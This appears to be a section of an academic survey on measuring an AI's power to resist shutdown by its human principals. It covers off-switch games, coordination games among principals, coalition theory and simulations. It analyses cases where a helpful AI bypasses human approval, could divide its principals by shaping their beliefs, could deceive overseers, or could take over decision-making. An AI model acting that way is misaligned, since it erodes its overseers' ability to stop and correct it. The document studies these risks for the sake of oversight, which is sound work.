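A working switch and a simple procedure for using it still leave the question of whether anyone will ask for shutdown at the right time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build this into a property they call *shutdown instructability*, which has three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the AI shuts down whenever the human asks.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks whenever, given what she can observe, she should expect a worse result from letting the AI continue than from shutting it down.
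- *Caution*: shutting the AI down has an expected value of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral result.

Vigilance describes the human's behaviour, but an instructable AI has to ensure that she is vigilant, for example by not deceiving her. Caution prevents the AI from making itself so indispensable that she never has a reason to ask.

Carey and Everitt prove that an instructable AI benefits the human on average. When she should ask for shutdown, she does, the AI obeys, and she gets the value of shutdown. In every other case, continuing is worth at least as much as shutdown. Therefore

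expected value of using the AI ≥ expected value of shutting it down ≥ 0

Obedience and vigilance together give the first inequality, and caution gives the second. Obedience does not help without vigilance, because the AI may be ready to obey a request that nobody makes. A tester who sends the shutdown command herself therefore measures obedience but not whether the principals would have sent it. In the example of the three principals, she would be assuming that all three had noticed the problem.

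A human can be vigilant without knowing everything. Suppose that letting an AI act gains her 10 with probability 0.9 and loses her 50 with probability 0.1, and that she can't tell the two cases apart. The expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, so she can let it act and still be vigilant. If a monitor reveals the bad case, vigilance requires her to stop the AI there, and the expected value rises to 9. But the definition calculates these expectations from the AI's true behaviour, so she has to respond correctly to the real odds even when she doesn't know which case she is in. If the real chance of a loss is 0.3, the expected value is −8, and she must ask for shutdown every time, even if the AI looks harmless.

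She could also be vigilant by asking for shutdown whatever she sees. More information about the AI's plans lets her stay vigilant with fewer requests.

Carey and Everitt connect vigilance to Turner's idea of non-obstruction. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. This result requires vigilance to be certain, because for any lapse they can construct values under which it seriously harms her. They accept that existing methods may not reach this standard. They point out that the definition refers to the human's true values, and that designers who knew these could build an AI to pursue them directly, with much less need for instructions. To promote vigilance in practice, they suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, and tools that detect lies by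 examining an AI's internal workings.

Shutdown instructability depends on both the AI and the particular human. An AI that passes a test with an expert overseer may fail with a tired clerk, even if it obeys both equally well.

### When the AI knows things that people don't

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether an AI designed to help people would leave its off-switch alone. Their model has a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. If U is the value of the action to her and being off is worth 0, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because she allows the action only when it is good. This is at least as much as the robot could get by acting or switching itself off, so it has no reason to bypass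 her.

In that game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives each player private observations. In its main example, an AI helps a user delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and neither player can tell the other what they know. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Doing nothing is worth 0.

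If the AI always waits, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So the best arrangement bypasses the user half the time, even though she chooses perfectly and the AI has no goals of its own. When the AI always waits, a user on version 1.0 can't tell legacy code from modern code, so she has to refuse both, even though the legacy code would have worked.

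Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to the human if its observations add nothing to hers, and that it never needs to defer if her observations add nothing to its own. However, they also prove that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. Giving the AI less information or letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also make it defer less.

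Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, attributes this to the information that waiting conveys. For example, an AI has either a minor or a major repair to make, and its manager can't tell which. The day is quiet, busy, or an audit day. All six combinations of repair and day are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Day | Value of a minor repair | Value of a major repair |
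|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 6 |
| Busy | 3 | −4 |
| Audit | −1 | −5 |

At first the manager knows only whether there is an audit. The AI should always wait for her. She refuses on audit days and approves on other days, which gives an average result of 1. If the AI made minor repairs without asking, the average would fall to 0.83.

Now suppose that she also learns whether the day is busy. If the AI still waits for her approval on every repair, she refuses on busy days too, because a major repair would lose more on those days than a minor one would gain. The average is 1.17. But if the AI makes minor repairs at once and waits only on major ones, she can infer that every request concerns a major repair. She approves on quiet days and refuses on busy ones, and the average rises to 1.5. She now sees half as many requests, however, and can no longer prevent a minor repair during an audit.

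The extra information never lowers the best average result the two can achieve, but it can reduce how often the human can say no. A tester therefore can't give the modelled principals more information and assume that the AI would keep asking as often as before. The best remedy in this example is to let the AI tell the manager which repair it has in mind. She can then make every decision herself, and the average result is 1.67.

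These results concern a single decision by an AI that shares the human's goals, where the human is rational and giving feedback takes no time or effort. They don't predict what an AI with other goals would do. They do show that bypassing people isn't always a sign of bad goals, because a helpful AI may do it when the people are missing a fact.

Nayebi proposes to remove the problem by ranking the AI's objectives. Deferring to the human comes first, then keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. An AI that followed this ranking would always wait, whatever each side knew. In the repair example without communication, giving the manager this veto would lower the average from 1.5 to 1.17. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi still has to assume that the human is vigilant, because a human who approves harmful requests gains little from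 being asked.

### Why commitments give people power

People also need to know how an AI will respond to them. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person can learn from an AI's past behaviour but can't observe the policy that will govern its future behaviour. Heitzig and Potham ask what happens if the AI can make a binding commitment that rules out some of its own future actions.

Suppose a perfectly rational person thinks the AI might take any action it hasn't ruled out, and her goals don't depend on whether it makes a commitment. Heitzig and Potham prove that if the AI fully maximises human power, it does at least as well, and typically better, by committing in advance to the policy that would have been best without a commitment. The person can plan better when she knows how the AI will react.

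A person can request a service from an AI by pressing one of two unlabelled buttons. The left button gets her service A and the right button gets her service B, but she thinks the reverse is equally likely, so she picks at random and gets the service she wants half the time. With the reliability parameter ζ at 2, her individual power is log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit. If the AI publicly commits to its responses, she always gets the service she wants, and her power rises to 1 bit. The AI responds to each button exactly as before, so the gain of two bits comes entirely from her knowledge. Her empowerment, which does not depend on what she knows, is 1 bit in both cases.

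By the same reasoning, an AI that committed to halting on a particular signal would give its principals a plan they could identify and trust. But the theorem applies only if the commitment is binding. An AI that just announces how it will behave can still act differently, so its principals may be wrong to rely on the announcement.

### The three principals with incomplete information

In the running example, each principal notices the problem with probability 0.6. Suppose for now that they notice independently and don't alert each other. If they are fully competent, each succeeds with probability 0.6, so the AI's measured power is 0.352. This is the same as when all three noticed but each operated the control correctly 60% of the time.

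With competence at 0.8 as well, each principal succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the AI's measured power is 0.530.

| | All three notice | Each notices with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully competent | 0 | 0.352 |
| Correct with probability 0.8 | 0.104 | 0.530 |

Missing information alone raises the AI's power by 0.352, and imperfect competence alone raises it by 0.104. Together they raise it by 0.530, more than the sum of the two. When all three principals notice the problem, the group can tolerate one mistake, but if one principal misses it, both of the others must get it right.

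Only the product of the two probabilities matters here, so better information can make up for mistakes. If a clearer alarm raised the chance of noticing from 0.6 to 0.75, each principal would succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The AI's power would fall to 0.352, the same as if the principals had the original alarm but never made mistakes.

### Should the model credit people with facts they lack?

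Assuming full information gives a useful lower limit on the AI's power. If the AI finishes against principals who know everything and use it well, it will also finish against principals who know less. The figure also stays the same when somebody reads a manual or a new shift comes on duty. Another reason to assume full information is that people can learn. A manager who discovers that an AI is ignoring her will call an engineer or look for the wiring diagram, so a model that fixes her knowledge at the moment of refusal overstates the AI's power.

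The main objection to assuming full information is that it gives the modelled people facts they have no way to discover, just as assuming perfect competence gives a prisoner the twitches that would disable his guards. In the three-principal example, assuming full information lowers the AI's measured power from 0.352 to 0 even when the principals are fully competent. It also prevents the measure from detecting that an AI is hiding information, because the modelled principals know the hidden facts anyway.

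The arguments for full information are good reasons to calculate that figure, but they don't justify using it as an estimate of the AI's real power. For an estimate, the model should treat getting information as a step in the principals' plan that takes time and can fail. Suppose an operator faces the two unlabelled buttons and needs ten minutes to find the wiring diagram. If the AI needs an hour to finish, the model can reasonably assume she knows which button is live, but if the AI needs only five minutes, she will have to guess.

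## Theory: whether the modelled people act together

So far, the three principals have acted without coordinating. But it takes two of them to stop the AI, so a refusal test also needs an assumption about how they interact.

### Passing on a warning

Suppose that whoever notices the problem tells the other two. The group then stays ignorant only if all three miss it, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064. Otherwise all three know, and the AI finishes with probability 0.104, as before:

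measured power = 0.064 + 0.936 × 0.104 = 0.161

Without warnings it was 0.530. The principals are no more observant or careful than before, so the whole difference comes from their talking to each other.

Warnings help because the three principals notice different things. If they all rely on the same alarm, either all of them notice or none do, so warnings don't help.

| | Fully competent | Correct with probability 0.8 |
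|---|---|---|
| Each notices separately, no warnings | 0.352 | 0.530 |
| All notice together or not at all | 0.400 | 0.462 |
| Each notices separately and warns the others | 0.064 | 0.161 |

The shared alarm makes the AI more powerful against perfect operators and less powerful against fallible ones than when each operator must notice separately and can't warn the others. Fallible operators benefit from having a backup person whenever the alarm works, but perfect operators don't need one and do slightly better when each has her own chance of noticing.

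These figures assume that every warning arrives in time and that colleagues believe it. If the messaging system is down half the time, the AI's power against the fallible principals is 0.346, midway between the figures with and without warnings.

### The stop game

People who know about a problem may still not act on it. Suppose now that the principals always notice the problem and never make mistakes, but each decides for herself whether to press the stop control. A successful stop is worth 2 to each of them. A principal who presses alone fails to stop the AI and loses 3, perhaps because her manager blames her for disrupting the project. She loses nothing if at least one other person presses too.

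If nobody else is going to press, a principal does best not to press, since pressing would lower her payoff by 3. Nobody pressing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which the AI's power is 1. But if at least two press, none of them could do better by not pressing, so this is also an equilibrium, in which the AI's power is 0. The principals have the same skill, information and desire to stop the AI in both equilibria, and only their expectations of each other differ.

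How confident does a principal need to be? If exactly one other person presses, joining in turns failure into success and gains her 2. If neither does, pressing costs her 3. If both do, the AI stops whatever she decides. So she should press if

2 × P(exactly one other presses) > 3 × P(neither presses)

A principal who thinks that each of the others will independently press with probability p should press when p is above 3/7. In another equilibrium, each principal presses with probability 3/7 and the AI's power is 0.606. This equilibrium is unstable, because any small shift in expectations moves the group towards pressing or staying out.

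The more people care about the result, the less confident they need to be that others will press before they press themselves. If a successful stop were worth 20 instead of 2, a principal should press once p exceeded about 0.07. But if she is certain that nobody else will press, she should not press, however much she values a stop.

The AI's power also depends on the design of the control. Suppose the principals decide one after another, and each can see who has already pressed. The last to decide will join a colleague who has pressed alone, because this gains her 2. The second principal can foresee this, so she will press even if the first has not. The AI's power is then 0, as long as the principals trust one another to reason this way.

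A tester who assumes that the principals are rational, informed and skilled has therefore not yet determined how powerful the AI is. Idealised principals avoid this problem only because they are defined as perfectly coordinated. Which equilibrium real people reach has to be determined by experiments on joint resistance.

### Does a possible coalition have power?

Political philosophers have argued over a very similar question. Republicans, meaning followers of a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, hold that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her. A slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Republicans also hold that citizens can keep a powerful state from dominating them, because they can resist it together.

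Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that these claims conflict. No citizen can resist the state alone, so the people's power over it depends on the possibility that they will act together. But if that possibility is enough for power, any group that could act together against you has power over you, and nobody is free. If it isn't enough, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone.

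One of Simpson's examples has the same structure as the stop control. A slave has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two are, and all three happen to be kind. Simpson considers a "Can Do" test, taken from Kolodny, in which we imagine one person's will changing while everyone else's stays fixed. By this test, no master has power over the slave. Simpson objects that the test misses powers that obviously exist. For example, three officials who must turn their keys at the same moment to launch a nuclear strike can launch one together, although none of them can do it alone. He adds a "Can Do Together" test, by which a group has the power to do something if its members would succeed if they all wanted to bring it about by coordinating. By this test, the three kind masters dominate the slave.

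Suppose three principals could jointly stop an AI but have no means of agreeing to do so, and each expects the others to stay out. Under the Can Do test, no principal can stop the AI, so its power is 1. Under the Can Do Together test, they can stop it, so its power is 0, even if they have never met. The first result does not account for how readily the others would join in if asked. The second depends on an agreement they cannot reach. Simpson says that a tester must first establish whether the people could coordinate, but that is the hard question in this case.

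Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might become a team can't yet act as one. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her if they worked together. But even if two of them want to, they can't do it as a pair unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as where to meet. Finding out is risky, since a stranger who hears the proposal may be appalled. Lovett and Pettit call a group *capable* if its members would have this shared knowledge of each other's wishes and of a plan whenever they came to want the same thing.

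This means citizens can be capable of resisting an abusive government but not of attacking a random individual. Civic groups and memories of past protests give people reason to expect support against the government. Someone who tried to rally them against an innocent neighbour would more likely be condemned.

The reply implies that, in a refusal test, people's ability to act together depends on the situation. Three principals who have rehearsed what to do when an AI makes unauthorised payments may be ready to act together in that case, but have no idea whom to call when it starts copying itself to other servers. A successful payments drill is therefore weak evidence that they could respond together to the copying.

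Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes two kinds of group. Some can only carry out plans they already have, such as lifesavers who have a response ready for each of a few emergencies. Others, such as a local council, can work out a new plan when circumstances change. Principals who have only a shutdown drill are like the lifesavers, so if an AI does something the drill doesn't cover, they may respond as three individuals instead of as a team.

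#### What the members would do

Ingham and Lovett (2019) formalize the reply in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*. In their game, two people can stop a third from doing something only if both contribute, which costs each of them c. Each knows how much the other values success. The game has two main equilibria. In one, both people contribute whenever each values success at c or more. In the other, neither contributes, however much they value success.

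Ingham and Lovett say that a group has an ability only if it meets two conditions:

- If the members all did their parts, they would succeed.
- If each of them wanted the result and cared enough, they would all do their parts.

Both equilibria meet the first condition, but only the one with contributions meets the second. They use the term *latent team* for a group that meets both conditions, and *mere multitude* for one that fails the second because of a collective action problem. Their game favours cooperation in some ways, since nobody can leave the work to someone else and everyone knows what the others want, but the group can still fail.

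In the stop game, this account puts the AI's power at 1 if the principals expect each other to stay out and 0 if they expect each other to press. It suits a refusal test better than the Can Do Together test does, because it depends on what people would do, including how they would respond to each other. It also explains a failure that a survey of the principals might miss. Suppose each principal privately loses confidence in the AI but believes that the other two still trust it. All three would tell an interviewer that they want to stop it, but none would press.

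One objection is that groups can form quickly. In another of Simpson's cases, one of the three masters is already looking for a partner, and only one other would have to change his mind. Kolodny similarly argues that if people have the material means to act together, this is likely to become known. Pettit accepts the point, but says it shows only that a dominating group is likely to form, not that one already exists.

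That distinction matters when asking whether someone is free today, but less in a refusal test, because the principals can become a team while the AI is still working on its project. A tester can treat forming a team as a step that takes time and may fail, like finding a wiring diagram.

Another difficulty is that a multitude may be fragile. If people in the stop game have even a small doubt that the others will stay out, they will press once they care enough. Ingham and Lovett discuss a related possibility, in which one person acts without much hope of support, a second sees this and joins, and others follow. They accept that if this would happen, the group had the ability all along.

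### Counting decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses coalitions to track how much control people keep as AI systems take on more decisions. The model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever all its members want the same thing. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it needs every one of its members to be decisive.

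Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people can lose control. People may lose their place in decisions, AI systems may gain a place, or AI systems may determine which options people get to consider.

The stop control has three minimal coalitions, one for each pair of principals. The table shows how some changes would affect the coalitions and the AI's power, assuming each principal still succeeds with probability 0.48 and the principals don't warn each other.

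| Change | Minimal coalitions | The AI's power |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three pairs of people | 0.530 |
| One principal loses access | One pair of people | 0.770 |
| An AI that never presses takes her place | One pair of people, two pairs of a person and an AI | 0.770 |
| A monitoring AI that always presses takes her place | One pair of people, two pairs of a person and an AI | 0.270 |
| Each principal's screen leaves out the stop option half the time | Three pairs of people | 0.855 |

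Minimal coalitions have two members in every row, so their size doesn't distinguish the rows. The number of coalitions changes when access is lost, and their composition changes when an AI is added. But neither distinguishes an AI that protects the project from one that helps people stop it. The missing stop option does the most damage but doesn't change the coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux want evaluations to check which options reach people as well as who takes part in the decision. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls control over the options the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people never learn what the AI has excluded. He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model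 affects human decision-making.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That coalition could consist of two powerful people, so whether AI systems have taken over depends on who its members are. In the version Boudreaux describes, AI systems are in control and would have to choose to give power back. By then people may also have lost the skills to take back control, and removing the AI systems from so many institutions would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could still restore human decision-making.

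Decisive coalitions are closer to Simpson's Can Do Together test than to Ingham and Lovett's account. They show what people could settle if they acted together, and they are the same in both equilibria of the stop game. They are therefore useful for checking whether people still have the formal means to stop an AI, but a refusal test must also cover whether people would use those means.

### The power of individuals and the power of groups

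A measure of human power faces a similar choice. Heitzig and Potham first calculate each person's individual power and then combine the results:

aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power), summed over people

The parameter ξ is positive, and a higher value gives more protection to the people with the least power. With ξ at 2, for example, no gain to three people who have one bit of power each could make up for taking away someone else's last bit.

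The formula depends only on what individuals can achieve. Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring each group's *collective power* by its ability to attain goals its members share. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about whether people have gained or lost power.

Suppose that the three principals can stop a project if two of them press, and that an AI assistant also answers each principal's mail whether she likes it or not. Each principal has four possible goals: that the project stops, that it continues, that the assistant answers her mail, or that it doesn't. Heitzig and Potham average over what other people might want, so assume that each of the others presses half the time. A principal who wants to stop the project then succeeds with probability 3/4, and so does one who wants it to continue. The assistant answers her mail for certain. With the reliability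 parameter ζ at 2 and no discounting, her power is

log₂( 0.75² + 0.75² + 1² + 0² ) = 1.09 bits

Now the AI removes the stop control and gives each principal a switch for her own assistant. The project always continues, but she can have her mail handled either way. Her power rises to log₂( 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 ) = 1.58 bits. Her colleagues' power rises to the same level, so the aggregate rises for every value of ξ. However, the group has lost its only means of stopping the project, so if its members act together, their collective power over whether it continues has fallen from 1 bit to 0.

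An AI that maximised the aggregate of individual power would favour this exchange. That is a strong reason to measure collective power as well, especially when people might want to stop something too large for any of them to stop alone.

Measuring collective power has its own problems. There are seven possible groups among three people and more than a million among twenty, and each group has to be assigned shared goals and a model of how its members would pursue them. That model has to include an assumption about coordination. If the principals in the stop game expect each other to stay out, their collective ability to stop the AI is 0, and if they expect each other to press, it is 1. A group can also be powerful while some of its members have no say in what it does, so measuring collective power can't replace measuring individual power.

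An AI could also influence what people expect of each other. Heitzig and Potham think that an AI designed to increase human power might give people false beliefs about what others will do, if true beliefs would leave them able to achieve less. In the stop game, a belief that the others will press would come true once everyone held it. To discourage such deception, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any difference between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts. An AI trying to avoid being stopped could use the same influence to divide its principals.

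### When the principals disagree

In the stop game, everyone wants to stop the AI. Among real principals there may be *disagreement*, where some would prefer it to continue, or *coordination failure*, where enough of them want to stop it but don't manage to. Both let the AI finish, but only coordination failure lets it do so against the wishes of enough people to stop it.

If only one of the three principals wants to stop the AI and it carries on, the two-person rule has worked as intended. If two want to stop it and the third refuses to take part, two are still enough under the rule, but both must press. Without warnings, the AI's power is then 0.770, the same as if the third principal had lost access. In the strategic version, each of the two must believe that the other will press with probability above 3/5, whereas 3/7 was enough when there were two others to rely on.

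*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a rule that turns people's conflicting preferences into a single result, and judges such rules by the standard criteria of social choice theory. This can help principals decide when a stop order should count as theirs, but it doesn't ensure that the people who favour stopping will act when the rule's result is to stop.

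The two problems can also combine, because people may not know whether others agree with them. Ingham and Lovett extend their game by letting each person know only how much she values success. We can apply one of their numerical cases to two principals who must both press to stop an AI. Each principal's value for stopping it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and pressing reduces her utility by 1/4.

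If each principal knew how much the other cared, both could press whenever both values were at least 1/4, which has probability 9/16. When they don't know, each principal in the cooperative equilibrium presses only if their own value is at least 1/2. A principal at that threshold expects the other to press half the time, so the expected benefit of pressing is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which equals the cost. Both press with probability 1/4, so the AI finishes with probability 3/4.

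The AI's 3/4 chance of finishing has two parts. With probability 7/16, at least one principal doesn't think stopping the AI is worth pressing for. With probability 5/16, both think it is, but at least one holds back because she can't count on the other. A refusal test concerns principals who want to stop the AI, so it should include only the 9/16 of cases in which both do. The AI finishes in 5/9 of these, so its measured power is 0.56. A tester who reported 0.75 would be counting principals' unwillingness to stop the AI as part of the AI's power.

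This cooperative equilibrium would also disappear if the payoff penalty for pressing rose slightly above 1/4. No threshold would then work, neither principal would ever press, and the AI's power would be 1. An honest poll beforehand could help by showing two willing principals that they agree. If it showed that one principal wanted the AI to continue, the two would still have to decide whose wishes should prevail.

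## Simulations with artificial humans

The examples with three principals are small enough to solve by hand. For larger worlds, researchers usually train simulated people and a simulated AI by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, and then measure what each can achieve. The researchers write the human model, so anyone can change it and rerun the simulation. This makes simulations good at showing whether an assumption about people raises or lowers an AI's power, and how. They can't show how large the effect would be for real people, because its size also depends on the map, goals and learning rules used in the simulation.

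### A human who learned without the AI

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulate a human who has never had to deal with a capable AI. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They give the human a random goal and train her to pursue it as well as possible while the AI just moves at random. They repeat this for many goals.
2. They freeze what she has learned for each goal, so that she can't adapt any further.
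3. They train the AI to pursue random goals of its own against each frozen human.

They then calculate both agents' POWER, the average ability to achieve many goals, in every state. They assume that the AI plays as well as possible against the human, and they calculate the human's POWER from her frozen behaviour, which was the best available before the AI learned but may no longer be. One reason for training the agents in this order is that learning together should lead to a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several.

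The first experiment used a 3×3 grid. Each agent can stand on any of the nine cells, even the same one, so there are 81 joint positions. A goal assigns each joint position a random reward between 0 and 1. When the two agents always have the same goal, their POWER is equal everywhere. The human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and she is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the central cell for both.

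When the goals are unrelated, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. The human has the most POWER when she is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. But the AI's POWER barely depends on where she stands, probably because it can exploit her fixed behaviour almost perfectly from anywhere, just as a player of matching pennies can always beat someone who only shows heads.

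To find how similar the goals must be to remove this conflict, they gave the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached 0 when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. This threshold depends on that way of mixing goals. Correlation is also a crude measure of agreement, since the agents' goals can agree on most outcomes even when the AI's favourite outcome, which it will aim for, is the human's worst.

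The correlation of −0.5 also depends on the choice of goals. The agents on this grid can't block each other, but each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. If it depended only on the agent's own position, neither could affect the other, and the correlation across the 81 positions would be exactly 0. The −0.5 therefore applies only to goals that involve the other agent and is not a general estimate of conflict between people and AI.

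The human model is also extreme, as its designers acknowledge. During training, the AI learns everything relevant about how the human behaves, while she never considers that a capable AI might exist, so we can learn little from the model about imperfect information. It also assumes that the AI learns so much faster than the human that her behavior seems fixed by comparison. The designers consider this a useful picture of the long run but a poor one of the transition to it. The AI also always moved at random while the human was learning. The designers say a different starting policy could change both agents' POWER significantly, but they did not test one.

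A simple case shows how much the freezing could matter. Suppose the human has to pass through one of two equally short corridors, and the AI can block only one. A frozen human always takes the same corridor, so the AI always stops her. If she chose at random, the AI would stop her half the time. If she could see which corridor was blocked before choosing, the AI would never stop her. The AI's power to keep her out is therefore 1, 1/2 or 0, depending only on how we assume she chooses.

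#### Blocking the way

The follow-up experiment used a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells and two agents with unrelated goals. Harris and simonsdsuo varied how far ahead the agents planned and whether they could share a cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
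| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each loses options when the other stands next to it, so both prefer to keep their distance. But the ban worsened the conflict between far-sighted agents, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly the positions where it could do this. The option had no visible effect on the AI's POWER until γ rose above about 0.9, when the effect appeared quite abruptly.

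So even the direction of an effect can depend on a setting such as the planning horizon. The mechanism is more convincing than any of the four numbers, because we can see where the AI would have to stand and why the human could not get out. A human who could adapt might learn to avoid the corridor so that she isn't trapped, but she would still lose access to whatever she wanted there.

### People whom an AI tries to help

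The AI in those experiments pursues its own goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead train a robot to increase a person's power. In their model, the person sometimes acts out of habit and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational. She has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, and she plans for the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out.

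In one simulation, the only human is on the wrong side of a locked door that she can't open. The robot doesn't know where she wants to go, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. It learned these steps without being rewarded for them, because each one helped the human reach more cells.

This is good evidence that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but it is a weak test of the human model. Suppose that the human can reach 4 cells with the door locked and 16 with it open, and that she successfully reaches any accessible cell she aims for with probability c. With the reliability parameter ζ at 2, as in the simulation, and no discounting, opening the door increases her individual power by

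log₂(16c²) − log₂(4c²) = 2 bits

The gain is the same whether she always succeeds or fails half the time, so a robot that badly misjudged her competence would still open the door.

The human model makes more difference in some of the cases that Heitzig and Potham work out mathematically. In one, the robot can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it would permanently remove nearly all the others. In a numerical example where she could otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals, the robot gives her the pill only if it estimates that her probability of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Few human models could be accurate enough to show whether the probability is that low, so the robot's choice would depend largely on an untested assumption.

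Human competence also affects an AI's power when nobody opposes the AI. In another case, a robot opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control some part of the world. The person it is helping can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay the next box. It ends up with more power than she has, although it was only trying to increase hers. If she could learn to read the other labels, the robot would have a reason to hand over those switches too.

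#### When help for one person harms another

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), an earlier version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a bystander. An AI assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment and ignores the bystander. Both people want to reach a star on a grid, and they can stand on it together, so their goals don't conflict. They can't move the boxes on the grid or walk through each other.

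In one layout, the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway that the bystander needs, and leaves it there. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another layout, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps, and it does so more often as training goes on. The bystander's movements can get in the user's way, which may be why freezing the bystander increases the user's empowerment.

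The researchers then made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the goal and a key that the people had to touch first. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway. The researchers had designed the map by hand around a bottleneck, so these figures don't estimate how often an assistant would harm bystanders in a home or a hospital. But the experiment shows that this harm doesn't require a malicious AI or people with conflicting goals.

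When the assistant maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment, most of the harm disappeared. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant change in the rest, but the user collected less reward than before.

The assistant calculates empowerment as if people moved at random, which is an unusually pessimistic model of humans. Yang and colleagues defend this as a worst-case assumption for when the assistant doesn't know how the user behaves. The assumption gives distant places almost no value, because someone who chooses at random among four directions follows a particular five-step route with probability 1/1024, whereas a person who wanted to go there would walk there directly. A model of purposeful people could therefore change which boxes the assistant moves, though the assistant might still block the hallway.

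Letting the bystander respond would probably matter more. The simulated bystander can't push the box back, complain to the assistant or ask the user to intervene. Any of these could undo the harm in the hallway, so the simulation may exaggerate how much a real bystander would lose. If the assistant can also freeze people, it may be able to stop the bystander from responding.

### A partner who might turn hostile

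A penalty on power also needs a model of how others might behave. Li and Dennis train cooperating agents to avoid situations where one of them could do great damage to another. They measure an agent's power over its partner by how much of the partner's future reward it could destroy if it took the most harmful action available for a single step. Each agent then maximises

task reward − λ × the power that others have over it

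where λ sets the size of the penalty. In a small example, an agent can choose an option that pays 3 but lets an opponent take everything, or a safe option that pays 2. The risky option is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe one once λ is above 1/3.

The penalty has to apply in every state, including states that the agents reach only if somebody misbehaves. If it applied only at the start, the agents would plan for only one hostile action by a partner and would stop guarding against others once it had happened.

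Li and Dennis tested the method in a cooking game for two agents. A shared pot is nearby, and each cook has a private pot further away. The fastest plan uses the shared pot and makes nine soups, but a partner can spoil a soup in that pot by adding the wrong ingredient. If both cooks use their private pots, they make eight. With λ at 0.25, the penalty reduced the average task reward by 10%, from 104.9 to 94.4. It also reduced the power that each cook's partner held over them by about 60%, from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77.

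In a more dangerous version, a wrong ingredient causes an explosion that reduces the reward by 100,000. With λ at 0.0001, the penalty cut average power from about 140,000 over one agent and 242,000 over the other to less than 140 over each. Task reward again fell by a tenth. Li and Dennis also tried a simpler method, randomly replacing a partner's action with a hostile one during training, with probability λ. This left the agents exposed to explosions, partly because hostile actions were too rare for them to learn from. Training an AI on records of real people could have the same weakness, because those records may contain very few serious failures.

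The model makes these artificial partners very good at sabotage. If a partner instead makes a random mistake, and only one of the six possible actions is harmful, the expected damage is a sixth of the worst case. We can use this figure to recalculate each agent's average score in the explosion game after subtracting the penalty.

| Assumed behaviour of the partner | Agents trained without the penalty | Agents trained with the penalty |
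|---|---|---|
| Takes the most harmful action | 91 and 81 | 94 and 94 |
| Takes a random action | 102 and 101 | 94 and 94 |

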